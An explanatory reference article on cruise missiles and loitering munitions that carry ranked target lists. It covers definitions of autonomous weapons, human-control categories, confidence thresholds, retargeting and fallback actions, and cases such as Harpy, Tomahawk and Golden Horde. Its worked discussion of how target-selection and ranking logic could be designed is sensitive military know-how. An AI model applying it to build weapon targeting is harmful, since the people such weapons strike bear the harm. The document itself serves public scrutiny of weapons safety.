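# Cruise and loitering munitions with prioritised target lists and retargeting logic, and the safety questions they raise

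## What are these weapons, and what is a prioritised target list?

A cruise missile is a guided missile that flies under power for most of its route to a target. A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that can wait over an area before it attacks. Some weapons of both kinds, and some guided bombs, are launched with more than one possible target in memory. Before launch, the crew or planning staff load a prioritised target list, which is a set of places, objects or types of object ranked in order of preference. Rules loaded with the list determine which entry the weapon attacks and what happens if the preferred one is missing. Depending on the entries, the person who launches the weapon may know exactly what it will hit or only what sort of thing.

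### Flying out and waiting

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states have acquired, and places the type somewhere between a missile and a drone. A loitering munition destroys itself in the attack, as a missile does, but it can also circle while an operator or its own sensors search for a target. Engineers developed the early models, including the Israeli Harpy, in the 1980s and early 1990s to attack air-defence radars. Radar crews move their equipment, so an attacker may know that a radar is in the area without knowing where.

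A cruise missile spends nearly all its flight travelling to its target. A loitering munition spends part of its flight waiting, though small ones may wait only minutes. The Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, can fly for more than thirty hours. Bode and Watts put that at over a hundred times the endurance of the Switchblade 300, an American loitering munition that a soldier can carry.

Cost separates the two as well. Estimates for a Switchblade 300 start at $6,000, and Bode and Watts think something near $50,000 more likely. A Hellfire, a short-range missile that drones and helicopters carry, averages about $140,000, and a modern long-range cruise missile usually costs more than a million. Cheap weapons fly in large numbers. In October 2025 Russia sent roughly 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, according to Kateryna Bondar and Matt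 Mande in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank. (Most Shaheds fly straight to loaded coordinates and hardly loiter at all, so the category has untidy edges.)

Operators of many loitering munitions can "wave off", or call off, an attack over the data link, the radio connection through which a weapon reports and receives orders in flight. They can also land and recover some models. With many traditional missiles, they can do neither. But some newer cruise missiles have a data link, and the Harpy, a loitering munition, can attack a radar with no human intervention after launch.

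### Three kinds of entry on one list

An entry on a target list can be a fixed location, a particular object, or a type of object. A hypothetical mission shows how much this difference matters.

An army wants to stop rocket fire on a river crossing. Its staff load a single weapon with three entries, in this order:

1. an ammunition store at known coordinates;
2. a rocket-launcher truck that a reconnaissance drone filmed at a crossroads just before launch;
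3. any launcher of the same model inside a box ten kilometres on each side.

The weapon needs twenty minutes to reach the area and may then search for thirty.

The staff have images of the ammunition store, can count the houses near it, and can pick an hour when the street is usually empty. They don't know whether anything has changed since the last image.

The planners know which truck they want to hit and why, but not where it will be. At 30 kilometres an hour, it can travel ten kilometres while the weapon is on its way, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Nobody can check the surroundings of every point in that circle beforehand. The seeker (the sensor and processing that find and follow a target) may also be unable to distinguish the truck from another of the same model.

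For the last entry, nobody on the staff has seen what the weapon will hit. The box may hold six launchers or none. One of them may be a burnt-out wreck, or stand beside a clinic. The weapon relies on automatic target recognition, software that matches sensor data to a target profile without a person looking. The profile is the set of features, such as a shape or a heat pattern, that the weapon treats as marking something it may attack. At launch, the staff know a description, a boundary and a time limit. Bode and Watts likewise note that operators of loitering munitions can anticipate the broad category of target and still be unsure when and where the attack will happen.

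The ranking itself adds some uncertainty, because the staff cannot be sure at launch which of the three entries the weapon will attack. A list is only as definite as the loosest entry the weapon can reach, so two well-defined entries at the top do not help if the weapon passes both and starts searching the box.

### Who changes the target

Retargeting means changing a weapon's target after launch. A person can order the change or the weapon can make it on its own, and an observer on the ground could not tell which had happened.

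Suppose the ammunition store has already burnt down. With a data link, an operator can see the ruin on a video feed, find the truck, and send the weapon there. Without a link, the weapon reaches the coordinates, its seeker detects nothing that matches the target, and it follows a rule loaded before launch to move to the next entry on the list. The weapon may hit the same truck either way, but in the first case the operator has seen the current scene, while in the second the last human judgement is at least twenty minutes old and concerned a situation the planners could only imagine. Designers can also combine the two approaches, so that the weapon proposes a new target and waits for a person to confirm it.

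If the weapon runs out of acceptable targets, its fallback is to abort, crash at a chosen point or strike a default location. Striking a default location is still an attack, so planners have to scrutinise that location as closely as any other entry on the target list.

### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross promotes the laws of war and has asked states for new rules on autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines these as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. This means that after a person activates the weapon, it applies force in response to sensor information and a generalised target profile. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

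This definition is broad. It does not require artificial intelligence, and it covers mines and "certain" loitering munitions. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in other functions, such as navigation or locking on to a target that somebody has already defined.

Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ..." This is close to the ICRC's wording, though the directive does not apply to mines. The directive also defines a category that the ICRC does not use, the semi-autonomous weapon system, which is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator."

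If nobody approves the strike in flight, the two sets of definitions sort list entries roughly like this:

| Entry on the list | US directive | ICRC definition |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed location | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| One particular object | Semi-autonomous, if procedures make it likely that the seeker will meet only that object | Not autonomous, if the weapon just locks on to it |
| One particular group of objects | Semi-autonomous | Arguable, since the weapon picks the member |
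| Type of object | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The two vocabularies also differ on what counts as a bad outcome. In this reference, a false attack is an attack on something the weapon wrongly accepted as a valid target, such as an ambulance that matched the profile of a launcher. The Department of Defense's wider term, "unintended engagement", also covers unacceptable harm to bystanders, so a hit on a real launcher beside a clinic could be an unintended engagement without being a false attack.

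### Does choosing a type count as choosing a target?

Under the wording of the 2023 directive, an operator who loads a profile for one model of launcher has not selected a target. The glossary describes a specific target group as a discrete one, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla of ships. It excludes both a general class of targets and a specific type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft."

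The department took just over ten years to write that down. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), his annotated copy of the new text, he describes the phrase "specific target groups" as a source of "considerable confusion". He calls its new definition the most significant clarification in the document, because it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is.

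The U.S. Department of Defense directive classifies weapons by intention and procedure as well as by capability, so even a weapon with only target types on its list can be hard to classify. Prioritising targets does not make a weapon autonomous, because the directive expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to prioritise targets that an operator has selected. Using a seeker that works from a type profile does not make it autonomous either. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers munitions that lock on after launch, provided that their users follow procedures to "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's "acquisition basket", roughly the area it can search, when it switches on.

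In the launcher truck example, if the staff fire from nearby and the seeker switches on over the crossroads a minute later, the truck is probably the only launcher in view, and the weapon is semi-autonomous. If they fire from far away and the seeker switches on after twenty minutes over a road full of launchers, the same weapon with the same software is selecting among launchers the staff had not identified. The directive does not specify how likely it must be that the intended truck is the only launcher in view. This sort of question has long been central to arguments about the American anti-ship missile LRASM.

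The definitions also use different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected, so some weapons fit both definitions. The department addresses part of this overlap by reviewing any weapon with an autonomous mode as an autonomous weapon, but someone still has to decide whether a search function counts as such a mode.

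Groups of targets raise a different problem because their members can scatter. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security essay, describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one at a time. The operator did select that formation, but unless the drones can tell its tanks from others of the same model, they are in practice searching for a type of tank. The directive does not resolve this question, and that gap is the best argument for amending the text.

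### The argument over revision in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was in early September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December.

Just Security proposes keeping the existing categories but tightening them, mainly by stating how closely bounded a target group must be. It also argues that the directive leaves the question of very broad entries, such as "any armored vehicle", somewhat open. That overstates the gap, given the glossary's sentence on classes and types. Its argument about the scattered formation is stronger.

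In the CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande argue for a wider definition. They say the directive's test concerns a function, selecting and engaging targets, and that software which fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs munitions can also perform it. They would therefore count any agent that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside the munition or commands it from elsewhere.

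This matters for target lists because a person or a piece of software has to write them. If software picked the coordinates and nobody checked them, no operator selected the target, even if the missile is simple and stores only one set of coordinates. The proposal's weakness is its breadth. Bondar and Mande say the directive would then cover any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include planning tools that only make recommendations. The ICRC excludes such decision-support tools from its own definition.

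Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that in September 2026 states agreed on basic elements for a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The agreement came ahead of a November conference under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states discuss these weapons and make decisions by consensus.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, companies and journalists often skip these definitions and describe human control in terms of a loop. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the attack. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can step in. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the American semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with operator-supervised autonomous weapons, a subclass that lets operators stop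 an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

The loop labels match the directive's categories only loosely. A cruise missile with no data link, fired at one building, is out of the loop from launch, yet a person chose that exact building and the directive classes the missile as semi-autonomous. A munition that hunts for a type of vehicle while an operator watches is on the loop, although nobody chose the particular vehicle. The labels don't separate who chose the target from who can still prevent the attack, and for a weapon with a target list the answers can be quite different.

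A weapon's category can also change during flight. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, which is larger than the 300, could keep pursuing an operator-selected target after the link dropped, so a weapon launched with a human in the loop might finish its flight without one. Marketing can make the categories less clear. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which would put the operator in the loop. Outlook India notes that these categories are not universally agreed legal classifications.

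Even the Pentagon uses "human in the loop" in more than one way. In April 2026 it approved a revised targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed the text. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, their account on NDTV, quotes a description of current "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". By that wording, an officer who fires a missile with only target types on its list could claim to be in the loop because the officer initiated the launch, even though the missile is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

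## How does such a weapon choose a target, and when does it switch?

Planners make most of the choice before launch, when they set what the weapon may attack, where, in what order of preference and on how much evidence. In flight, the weapon's software applies those settings to whatever the seeker picks up. The steps follow a fairly standard order: mission data, limits of area and time, detection, recognition, ranking, commitment and, if something goes wrong or changes, a switch or a fallback action. Makers publish few details of how they build each step, but the order alone explains a good deal about how a weapon can attack the wrong thing.

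### What planners load

TWZ's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*, an analysis on a military news site, explains that planners program an ordinary cruise missile to look for one specific target, or a few alternates, in a specific area. If the match is too poor, the missile aborts. Some more advanced missiles, mainly anti-ship ones, can carry a library of target types and choose among them by rules that planners set. TWZ thinks the older missiles have avoided the moral scrutiny that autonomous weapons get because their targeting is so narrow.

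In the river-crossing example, the staff would load the three entries with their area and time limits, a minimum quality of match, and an instruction for what to do if nothing qualifies. People can get any of these wrong. One wrong digit in the coordinates of a corner could put a village inside the area, and no later step would catch the mistake because they all assume the area is correct.

When the box is right, it is probably the best protection in the sequence, because it doesn't depend on recognition. A weapon that may attack only inside the box won't attack a bus outside it, however much the bus looks like a launcher. The software must correctly locate both the weapon and the object, because a seeker near the edge of the box can detect objects well beyond it. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an article by a Swedish company that writes software for military drones,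 claims position estimates accurate to within one or two metres in field tests. That would be far more precise than a box needs, though the figure comes from the company's own trial.

Time limits reduce the risk of attacking on outdated information. A weapon that flies for twenty minutes and may then search for thirty can attack up to fifty minutes after launch, using reconnaissance gathered even earlier.

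### Detection and recognition

Detection picks out something that stands out from the background. Recognition compares it with a target profile and produces a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A false detection does no harm unless it passes the recognition step.

Some weapons look for a particular target at a known location and others search an area for any target of a given type, so the same match score means different things in the two cases. TWZ lists several missiles, among them Storm Shadow and the American JASSM, whose infrared seekers compare the scene with stored images of the target. Because the missile flies to known coordinates, the software only has to confirm that it has found the right building. A munition searching an area for launchers doesn't have a known target location, so any vehicle there is a candidate and the target profile has to distinguish launchers from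 all the others.

Nor is a confidence score the same thing as a probability of being right. It measures how well the sensed features fit what the software learned in training, and it can be high for a crane truck that happens to have the right outline. It also depends on where the training images came from. Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city. (How often high scores turn out to be wrong is a separate question, and one that needs test data.)

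Somebody then has to set the minimum score for an attack. TWZ points out that two users of the same drone might set this very differently. An army fighting for survival could accept a low match to get more attacks out of its drones, while one under pressure to spare civilians could insist on a high one. A claim that a weapon is accurate therefore means little without the minimum score used in the test.

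### Ranking, and why the minimum has to come first

Suppose two objects are in view, and the planners gave launchers a priority value of 10 and supply trucks a value of 3. Object A may be a launcher (confidence 0.40), and object B is probably a supply truck (confidence 0.95). An obvious way to rank them is to multiply value by confidence.

| Object | Priority value | Confidence | Product | Meets a 0.90 minimum? |
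|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.40 | 4.0 | No |
| B | 3 | 0.95 | 2.85 | Yes |

If the weapon ranks targets by the product, it attacks A, the doubtful object. Requiring a minimum confidence of 0.90 before ranking excludes A, so the weapon attacks B instead.

Multiplying isn't a silly rule. If the confidence scores were true probabilities, the product would be the expected military value of each attack. The trouble is that it treats the 0.60 chance that A is something else as costing nothing, as if the weapon would then hit an empty field. Suppose instead that a false attack has a cost, L, on the same scale as the priority values. The score becomes

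confidence × value − (1 − confidence) × L

which gives 4.0 − 0.6L for A and 2.85 − 0.05L for B. B overtakes A once L passes about 2.1. If a false attack is as bad as destroying a launcher is good, so that L is 10, A scores −2, which is worse than not attacking at all. B still scores 2.35.

Another problem with the plain product is that the more the planners want a target destroyed, the weaker the evidence on which the weapon will attack it. An object with a priority value of 10 beats B's score of 2.85 at any confidence above 0.285. If a commander badly wants launchers destroyed and raises their value to 30, any confidence above 0.095 is enough.

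Applying the minimum *after* the ranking causes a different problem. Suppose A ranks first but falls short of 0.90. Depending on how the designers wrote the next rule, the weapon either moves down to B or treats the list as exhausted and goes to its fallback action, even though an acceptable target is in view. If the fallback is a strike on a default location, the warhead goes somewhere nobody has looked at since launch, because of a check the designers added for safety. The limits on area and time should come before the ranking for the same reason.

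The minimum protects people only when the software gives a misidentified object a low confidence score. An ambulance that scores 0.97 as a launcher clears the minimum and then ranks first, with a priority score of 9.7.

Scaleout says its drone ranks all current detections by a weighted score, which it updates continuously as new detections arrive and old ones age. In its article, the company mentions a confidence threshold for picking up a lost target again, but doesn't say whether one applies before the ranking. That should be one of the first questions a buyer asks.

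### The Swedish demonstration of January 2026

One of the few public demonstrations of this kind of ranking used Scaleout's software. The arms maker BAE Systems Bofors showed its ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition) programme at a three-day event in Karlskoga, Sweden. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, a small drone flew over a snow-covered range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the parameters, and a user had pressed a button to start. A pilot with a continuous connection to the drone stood by throughout but did not intervene.

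Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance and finished the whole mission in under 320 seconds. A standby pilot would have had less than two minutes after the search ended to notice a bad choice of target and intervene.

Tom's Hardware also reports that the mission needed no communication. This and TechRadar's report of a continuous connection can both be true if the link was up but the software didn't rely on it. In that case, the demonstration showed only what the drone does while a pilot is watching and could take over. This flight didn't test Scaleout's claim about how the drone behaves with the link cut.

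"Picked its own target" is also a bit strong as a headline. Tom's Hardware reports that the mission flew under human-set parameters to engage an armoured engineering vehicle, and Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, a short company summary, describes the onboard logic as selecting targets by "mission requirements" and data from the surroundings. People seem to have decided what type of target mattered most, and the drone found one. Specifying the type comes close to naming the target on a range with a single engineering vehicle, but not on a road with twelve. Neither news account gives confidence scores or the number of trial runs, or says whether any civilian vehicles were among the objects, so the flight is evidence that a small drone can complete the sequence, but very little evidence of how often it would do so correctly.

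TechRadar noticed that BAE's own release on the event doesn't mention the strike. Tom's Hardware reports that nobody has yet ordered ALMA or used it in combat. Tom's Hardware also treats the flight in Scaleout's February article as a separate demonstration. The target types support this, since the article lists launcher, command and radar vehicles but no engineering vehicle.

### Commitment, and reasons to switch

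Designers have to choose when the software stops comparing candidates and steers at one object. If the weapon commits early, the scene can change before impact, but if it commits late, it may still be re-ranking objects in the last few seconds, when nobody could review a change. Several events can make a weapon switch targets before it commits and, in some designs, afterwards.

When a weapon cannot find a truck on its target list, its software cannot easily tell whether the truck has driven away or is hidden under a snow-covered net. The failure can also mean that the mission data are wrong or that the navigation system has an incorrect position for the weapon. Either error would be a reason for more caution, but the usual rule moves the weapon to the next entry in all these cases, and in the river-crossing list that entry is defined more loosely.

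Destroyed targets are hard to distinguish from intact ones because a burnt-out launcher keeps much of its shape. TWZ suggests that software could separate moving vehicles from stationary ones to avoid wasting drones on wrecks. This would work, but it would also favour any vehicle moving near a recent strike, including ambulances and recovery trucks.

When a target drops out of view behind a building or in fog, Scaleout's drone flies towards the last known position and keeps scanning until it finds the target again. The company presents this as an advantage, since a drone that lost its target at every gap would be useless. But the drone may find a similar vehicle instead, because even at 30 kilometres an hour, a truck covers 500 metres in a minute out of sight. Any approval an operator gave for striking the original truck doesn't cover the second vehicle.

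A higher-priority target may also appear while the weapon is on its way to a lower one. Scaleout says its system can react to this without an operator. This appeals to armies because they don't want to use a munition on a supply truck while a launcher drives past. But what was known about the truck's surroundings doesn't apply to the launcher, which may be passing a school. Designers could require the new target to outscore the current one by a clear margin, and could forbid switches in the last part of the flight. Either rule would also stop a weapon from switching back and forth between two objects with nearly equal scores.

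Some weapons also switch targets when people send them new orders. The best-documented case is the Tomahawk, the US Navy's long-range cruise missile. NAVAIR's *Tomahawk* (2025), a fact sheet from the navy's aviation command, states that the Block IV version, in service since 2004, can be redirected in flight over a two-way satellite link to any of 15 pre-programmed alternate targets or to any other GPS coordinates. It can also loiter over an area and use an onboard camera to send back pictures of damage. The newer Block V can also receive in-flight updates.

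In Naval Technology's description, a human strike controller redirects the missile to one of its fifteen alternates or to a new target. The public accounts don't describe a missile that works down the list by itself. The alternates are places, which planners could examine one at a time before launch. The option of "any" coordinates is looser, because a new point sent in mid-flight may have had a few minutes of checking, whereas the alternates had days. The missile will fly to either, and whether the new point gets the same scrutiny depends on the staff and their procedures.

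An order can also be wrong for ordinary reasons. The controller may have outdated information, or may send a correct order to the wrong missile. Calling off an attack by data link has the same weaknesses, and there is less time to do it.

### Lower standards as the fuel runs out

A loitering munition that cannot land will be lost even if it finds no target. This tempts designers to let it accept weaker evidence of a target towards the end of its flight. No maker or military appears to have described such a rule in public, so what follows is a question about design, not a description of any known weapon.

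Suppose the minimum confidence starts at 0.90 and falls by 0.02 for every minute of searching. If the same two objects, A and B, come into view in minute 26, the minimum is 0.38, so A's score of 0.40 passes and A again ranks first by the product. The minimum no longer prevents the weapon from choosing A, even though no one has changed a setting.

There is a reasonable argument for loosening the rules somewhat as fuel runs low. Early in the search, a weapon that passes up a supply truck may still find a launcher. Near the end it probably won't, so the truck becomes worth attacking. This supports accepting less valuable targets but not less certain ones, because low fuel has no bearing on whether A is a launcher or a bus. With a penalty of 10 for a false attack, attacking A still scores −2 in the last minute, while letting the munition go to waste scores zero. A sensible rule would relax the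 priority and leave the minimum confidence unchanged.

### When nothing on the list is acceptable

According to TWZ, a long-range drone that found no target could fly home for reuse, divert to a secondary fixed target that planners loaded before launch, or self-destruct. Other designs aim for a crash point, and a weapon with no rule comes down where it runs out of fuel, so who is in danger depends on the design.

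| Fallback action | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|
| Return and land | The recovery crew, and people under the route home |
| Self-destruct in the air | People below, wherever the weapon happens to be |
| Crash at a chosen point | Anyone who has come near the point since planners picked it |
| Strike a secondary target or default location | People around that place, perhaps at a busier hour than the planners assumed |
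| Fly on until the fuel runs out | Anyone in range |

Returning home seems safest for civilians, but many models cannot do it, and those that can would be landing armed beside their own side's soldiers. A crash point in a lake or an empty field is probably the next best choice if the planners' images are recent and the weapon can still navigate. A weapon that missed its target because its navigation failed may miss the crash point too. Striking a default location deserves suspicion because armies will like it as a way to get some use out of an expensive weapon.

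The most often cited crash point is that of Storm Shadow, an Anglo-French cruise missile (called SCALP in France) for high-value fixed targets such as bunkers. UK Defence Journal reports that the missile diverts to a crash point if it cannot locate its target, to prevent collateral damage, and that nobody can redirect it after launch. There appears to be no public official statement confirming the crash point, so the claim rests on press reporting. It is plausible, though, because planners who cannot redirect the missile have to decide before launch where it should go if it fails to find its target.

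People live near many of the places where missiles come down, so a planner choosing a crash point has to consider who could be hit. In March 2021, after British Typhoons had fired Storm Shadows at Islamic State caves in northern Iraq, an Iraqi news site published photographs of wreckage in the populated Hammam al-Alil district, south of Mosul. Janes, the defence publisher, identified it as a Storm Shadow or SCALP that had apparently failed to reach its target. The cause isn't public. The missile may have had an engine fault or hit something, and nothing suggests that it was heading for a crash point.

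### Golden Horde: a good choice that never reached the steering

A fallback action decided the outcome of a well-documented test in Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme to make guided bombs cooperate after release. On 15 December 2020, an F-16 from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida dropped two modified Small Diameter Bombs, which are gliding weapons with radios and, in this version, seekers that home on GPS jammers. This account comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which ran the programme.

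The two bombs began communicating with each other, and their seekers, which were built to find jammers, detected a GPS jammer. A simpler weapon might have attacked it immediately. But a mission planner had loaded these bombs with constraints, which AFRL calls rules of engagement, and under those rules the jammer was not the top priority. TWZ's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun* adds that the jammer was one of several potential targets on the range. The software then identified the two highest-priority targets.

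Neither bomb hit them. The weapons had an improper software load, so guidance commands never passed from the part that chose targets to the part that steered. Without updated target locations, both bombs struck a fail-safe location.

Detection, ranking, cooperation and the fallback all worked, and the bombs came down at a point that planners had picked in advance. AFRL called the test a first step and said it was very pleased with the results. Yet neither weapon hit the target its software had selected, and anyone who had examined only the selection logic would have passed them both. Planners can keep the fail-safe location clear on a test range, but in a war the same clerical mistake would send every bomb in the batch there, and the safety of anyone at that location would depend entirely on how carefully planners had chosen it.

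Before the next test, AFRL (2021) reported, the team fixed the software, made other improvements and checked the new version in hardware-in-the-loop simulations, in which real weapon hardware runs against a simulated flight. Four bombs flew in the test on 19 February 2021. This time the bombs identified a pop-up target, followed the preloaded rules, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them in a time-synchronised attack. The release does not give the number of targets or any miss distances.

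AFRL described the technology as semi-autonomous, saying that the bombs obey preloaded rules and use only "plays" from an approved list. A play is a set behaviour that a group of bombs can switch on or off when certain conditions hold, which AFRL compares to a quarterback's call in American football. But under Directive 3000.09, the classification depends on whether an operator selected the targets or the specific target group, and a list of approved behaviours doesn't establish that. The label would fit well enough if planners had loaded the position of every target. The pop-up target makes it harder to defend, as does AFRL's statement that the technology lets weapons respond "without real-time human intervention."

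At the time of the first test, in 2020, AFRL did not intend to field these particular bombs. After the second, in 2021, it cancelled planned flights with an air-launched decoy and moved the programme towards a simulation environment called the Colosseum, with one more bomb flight still scheduled. The Golden Horde tests are therefore not evidence about any weapon in service.

### How a group divides a list

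If two weapons rank the same objects by the same rules and don't communicate, both attack the highest-ranked one and leave the next one untouched. The later warhead may arrive when survivors and rescuers are at the site. There are several ways to avoid this.

Planners can keep drones from attacking the same target by sending each one to a separate "kill box", as TWZ describes. This needs no radio link in flight and is easy to check beforehand, since each weapon has its own boundary, but if a drone is lost, its box is left uncovered. The Golden Horde bombs instead divided the targets among themselves by radio. This adapts better to losses and surprises, but nobody can be sure at launch which bomb will hit which target.

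A person can also choose the targets. In January 2026 the software company Auterion (2026) announced a live-fire test at Camp Blanding in Florida in which one operator commanded three strike drones that destroyed three separate targets. This is the company's own account, although members of the US forces watched the test. One operator can plausibly look at each target when commanding three drones, but with thirty would more likely be approving a plan that the software had drawn up.

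Cooperation by radio also spreads mistakes. Scaleout's drones share their detections whenever a link is available. If one drone labels a bus as a launcher, the bus can appear as a launcher on every drone's map, with no indication that the label came from a single uncertain detection. Designers can limit this by making each weapon confirm a target with its own seeker before it attacks.

But confirmation is much less useful when every weapon runs the same software. Suppose that each of ten munitions has a 5% chance of mistaking a particular bus for a launcher. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one munition errs would be about 40%, but the chance that all ten do would be about one in ten trillion, and a rule that two weapons must agree would stop nearly all false attacks on the bus. If all ten instead use the same recognition model and see the bus from the same side in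 the same light, they are likely to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that all ten err and a 95% chance that none does. The average number of mistaken weapons is 0.5 in both cases, but with shared software all ten may attack the bus, and checking with a neighbouring drone would not catch the error.

Buying drones from several makers protects against a faulty engine or a supplier who runs out of parts, but not against a fault in software that all the drones carry. Army Recognition's *Auterion’s AI-Guided Swarm Drone Strike Test Signals the Future Battlefield* presents drones from different vendors as a route to resilience, though the footage it covers, from December 2025, shows a single autonomy package coordinating a mixed swarm in Germany.

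Scaleout says that its platform can push new models to whole swarms without manual intervention, and that what one battalion learns about an unfamiliar camouflage pattern will improve recognition for every other unit. That would be an advantage in a war where both sides repaint their vehicles every month. But an error would spread just as fast, and by the next morning every munition in the army could misidentify the same kind of bus as a target. Sending an update to a few weapons first and checking what they would have attacked could catch such errors, but it would delay the update for the rest.

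## Which weapons are known to work this way?

Solid public evidence exists for very few weapons that pick individual targets on their own. The evidence is strongest for the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars. Anti-ship missiles have done something close to this since the 1980s. For weapons that attack vehicles or people, the public record is mostly advertising, denials and wreckage.

Some targets are harder for a weapon to find and identify than others. A radar has to transmit to work, so a receiver can detect it from far away. A warship stands out on the flat sea because it is large and metal, but so do ferries and tankers. A military truck looks much like civilian trucks, and people live beside the roads it uses.

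### Radars

Histories usually date the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), to 1989. Before launch, the crew load a search area and the radio frequencies of the radars they want to attack. The munition launches from a canister on a truck, flies to the area, circles, and dives on the source of a matching signal. It can stay in the air for nine hours. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users, and quotes IAI's description of the weapon as "fully autonomous".

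A Harpy's target list specifies a type of radar within a set area, not a particular radar. If the radar shuts down during the dive, the weapon breaks off and resumes circling. This is a sensible precaution, since there is no longer a signal to show that a target is there. But the next matching signal may come an hour later from a different radar, in a place the crew never checked.

The Harpy NG, which IAI first showed in 2016, comes closer to the ranked lists described in the previous section. If it cannot find the target its operator designated, it can attack a secondary target or ditch in a chosen area, depending on how the crew programmed it. Its seeker also covers a wider range of frequencies, which helps against newer air defences but exposes more kinds of transmitter to attack unless planners narrow the profile. Taiwan has built a similar weapon, the Chien Hsiang, with a range of about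 1,000 kilometres, five times the Harpy's.

Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether any military has fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode. But early Harpies seem to have had no other mode, because they carried no camera and IAI developed a data link for the weapon only later.

A matching signal is good evidence that a transmitter of roughly the right kind is switched on. A bus might be mistaken for a launcher on camera, but it gives off nothing like the signal of an air-defence radar. This advantage is probably the main reason armies accepted the Harpy decades before anyone offered them a weapon designed to attack trucks.

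The signal is much weaker evidence of who owns the radar. Armenia and Azerbaijan both had S-300 air-defence systems when they went to war in 2020, so a profile loose enough to cover S-300 radars in general would have matched both sides' radars. Some weather, air-traffic and ship-navigation radars transmit in bands that military radars also use. The transmitter may also be a decoy. A radar parked beside an apartment block gives off the same signal as one in a desert, so a match does not help in judging who else a strike would kill.

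IAI's Harop is sometimes called the Harpy 2, but unlike the Harpy, it carries cameras and a two-way data link. According to IAI, the operator sends it to the area, picks a target on the video and can still call off the attack.

Azerbaijan has used the Harop in two wars over Nagorno-Karabakh. In April 2016 a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said that an Azerbaijani Harop had hit a bus and killed seven military volunteers. A *Time* article later suggested that they might have been the first people killed by a "killer robot". Bode and Watts think nobody can tell without knowing more about the strike, but if the operator used the Harop as IAI describes, a person chose the bus as the target. In 2020 Azerbaijan reportedly flew old biplanes converted to remote control towards Armenian air defences and used Harops to strike the radars that tracked them.

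Some analysts say the Harop homes in on radars by itself, but Watts and Bode list only cameras as its sensors. If their list is complete, the Harop cannot detect radar signals, and the analysts have confused it with its predecessor.

### Ships

In the early 1980s the US Navy introduced an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk with a range of roughly 450 kilometres. It flew at about the speed of an airliner, so it took about half an hour to cover that distance. A target ship moving at 30 knots could travel 28 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres, which might also contain other ships. The missile therefore flew a search pattern with its radar seeker on and attacked a ship that it found.

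The Navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk in the 1990s without having fired it in combat. The usual explanation is that officers could not be confident, from over the horizon, that the missile would find the ship they wanted rather than a neutral one, or find any ship at all. The Soviet fleet was also no longer much of a threat, and the Navy could convert the missiles for strikes on land, which it was carrying out often by then. Any of these reasons would have been enough, so people who cite the missile as an autonomous weapon that a navy gave up out of caution are probably oversimplifying.

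The Navy has since returned to the idea with the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, a Block V version with a seeker for targeting moving ships. Block V missiles can receive updates in flight, so their users need not rely on a ship's position from half an hour earlier.

Books and websites repeat a dramatic story about the Soviet P-700 Granit, a large supersonic missile that entered service in 1983. In this story, a submarine or cruiser fires a salvo, and one missile flies high to find the enemy fleet with its radar and pass targets to the others, which stay low. If defenders shoot down the leader, another missile climbs to replace it. In the same story, the missiles divide the ships among themselves by importance, starting with the aircraft carrier, and any missiles left over go to the next ships on the list.

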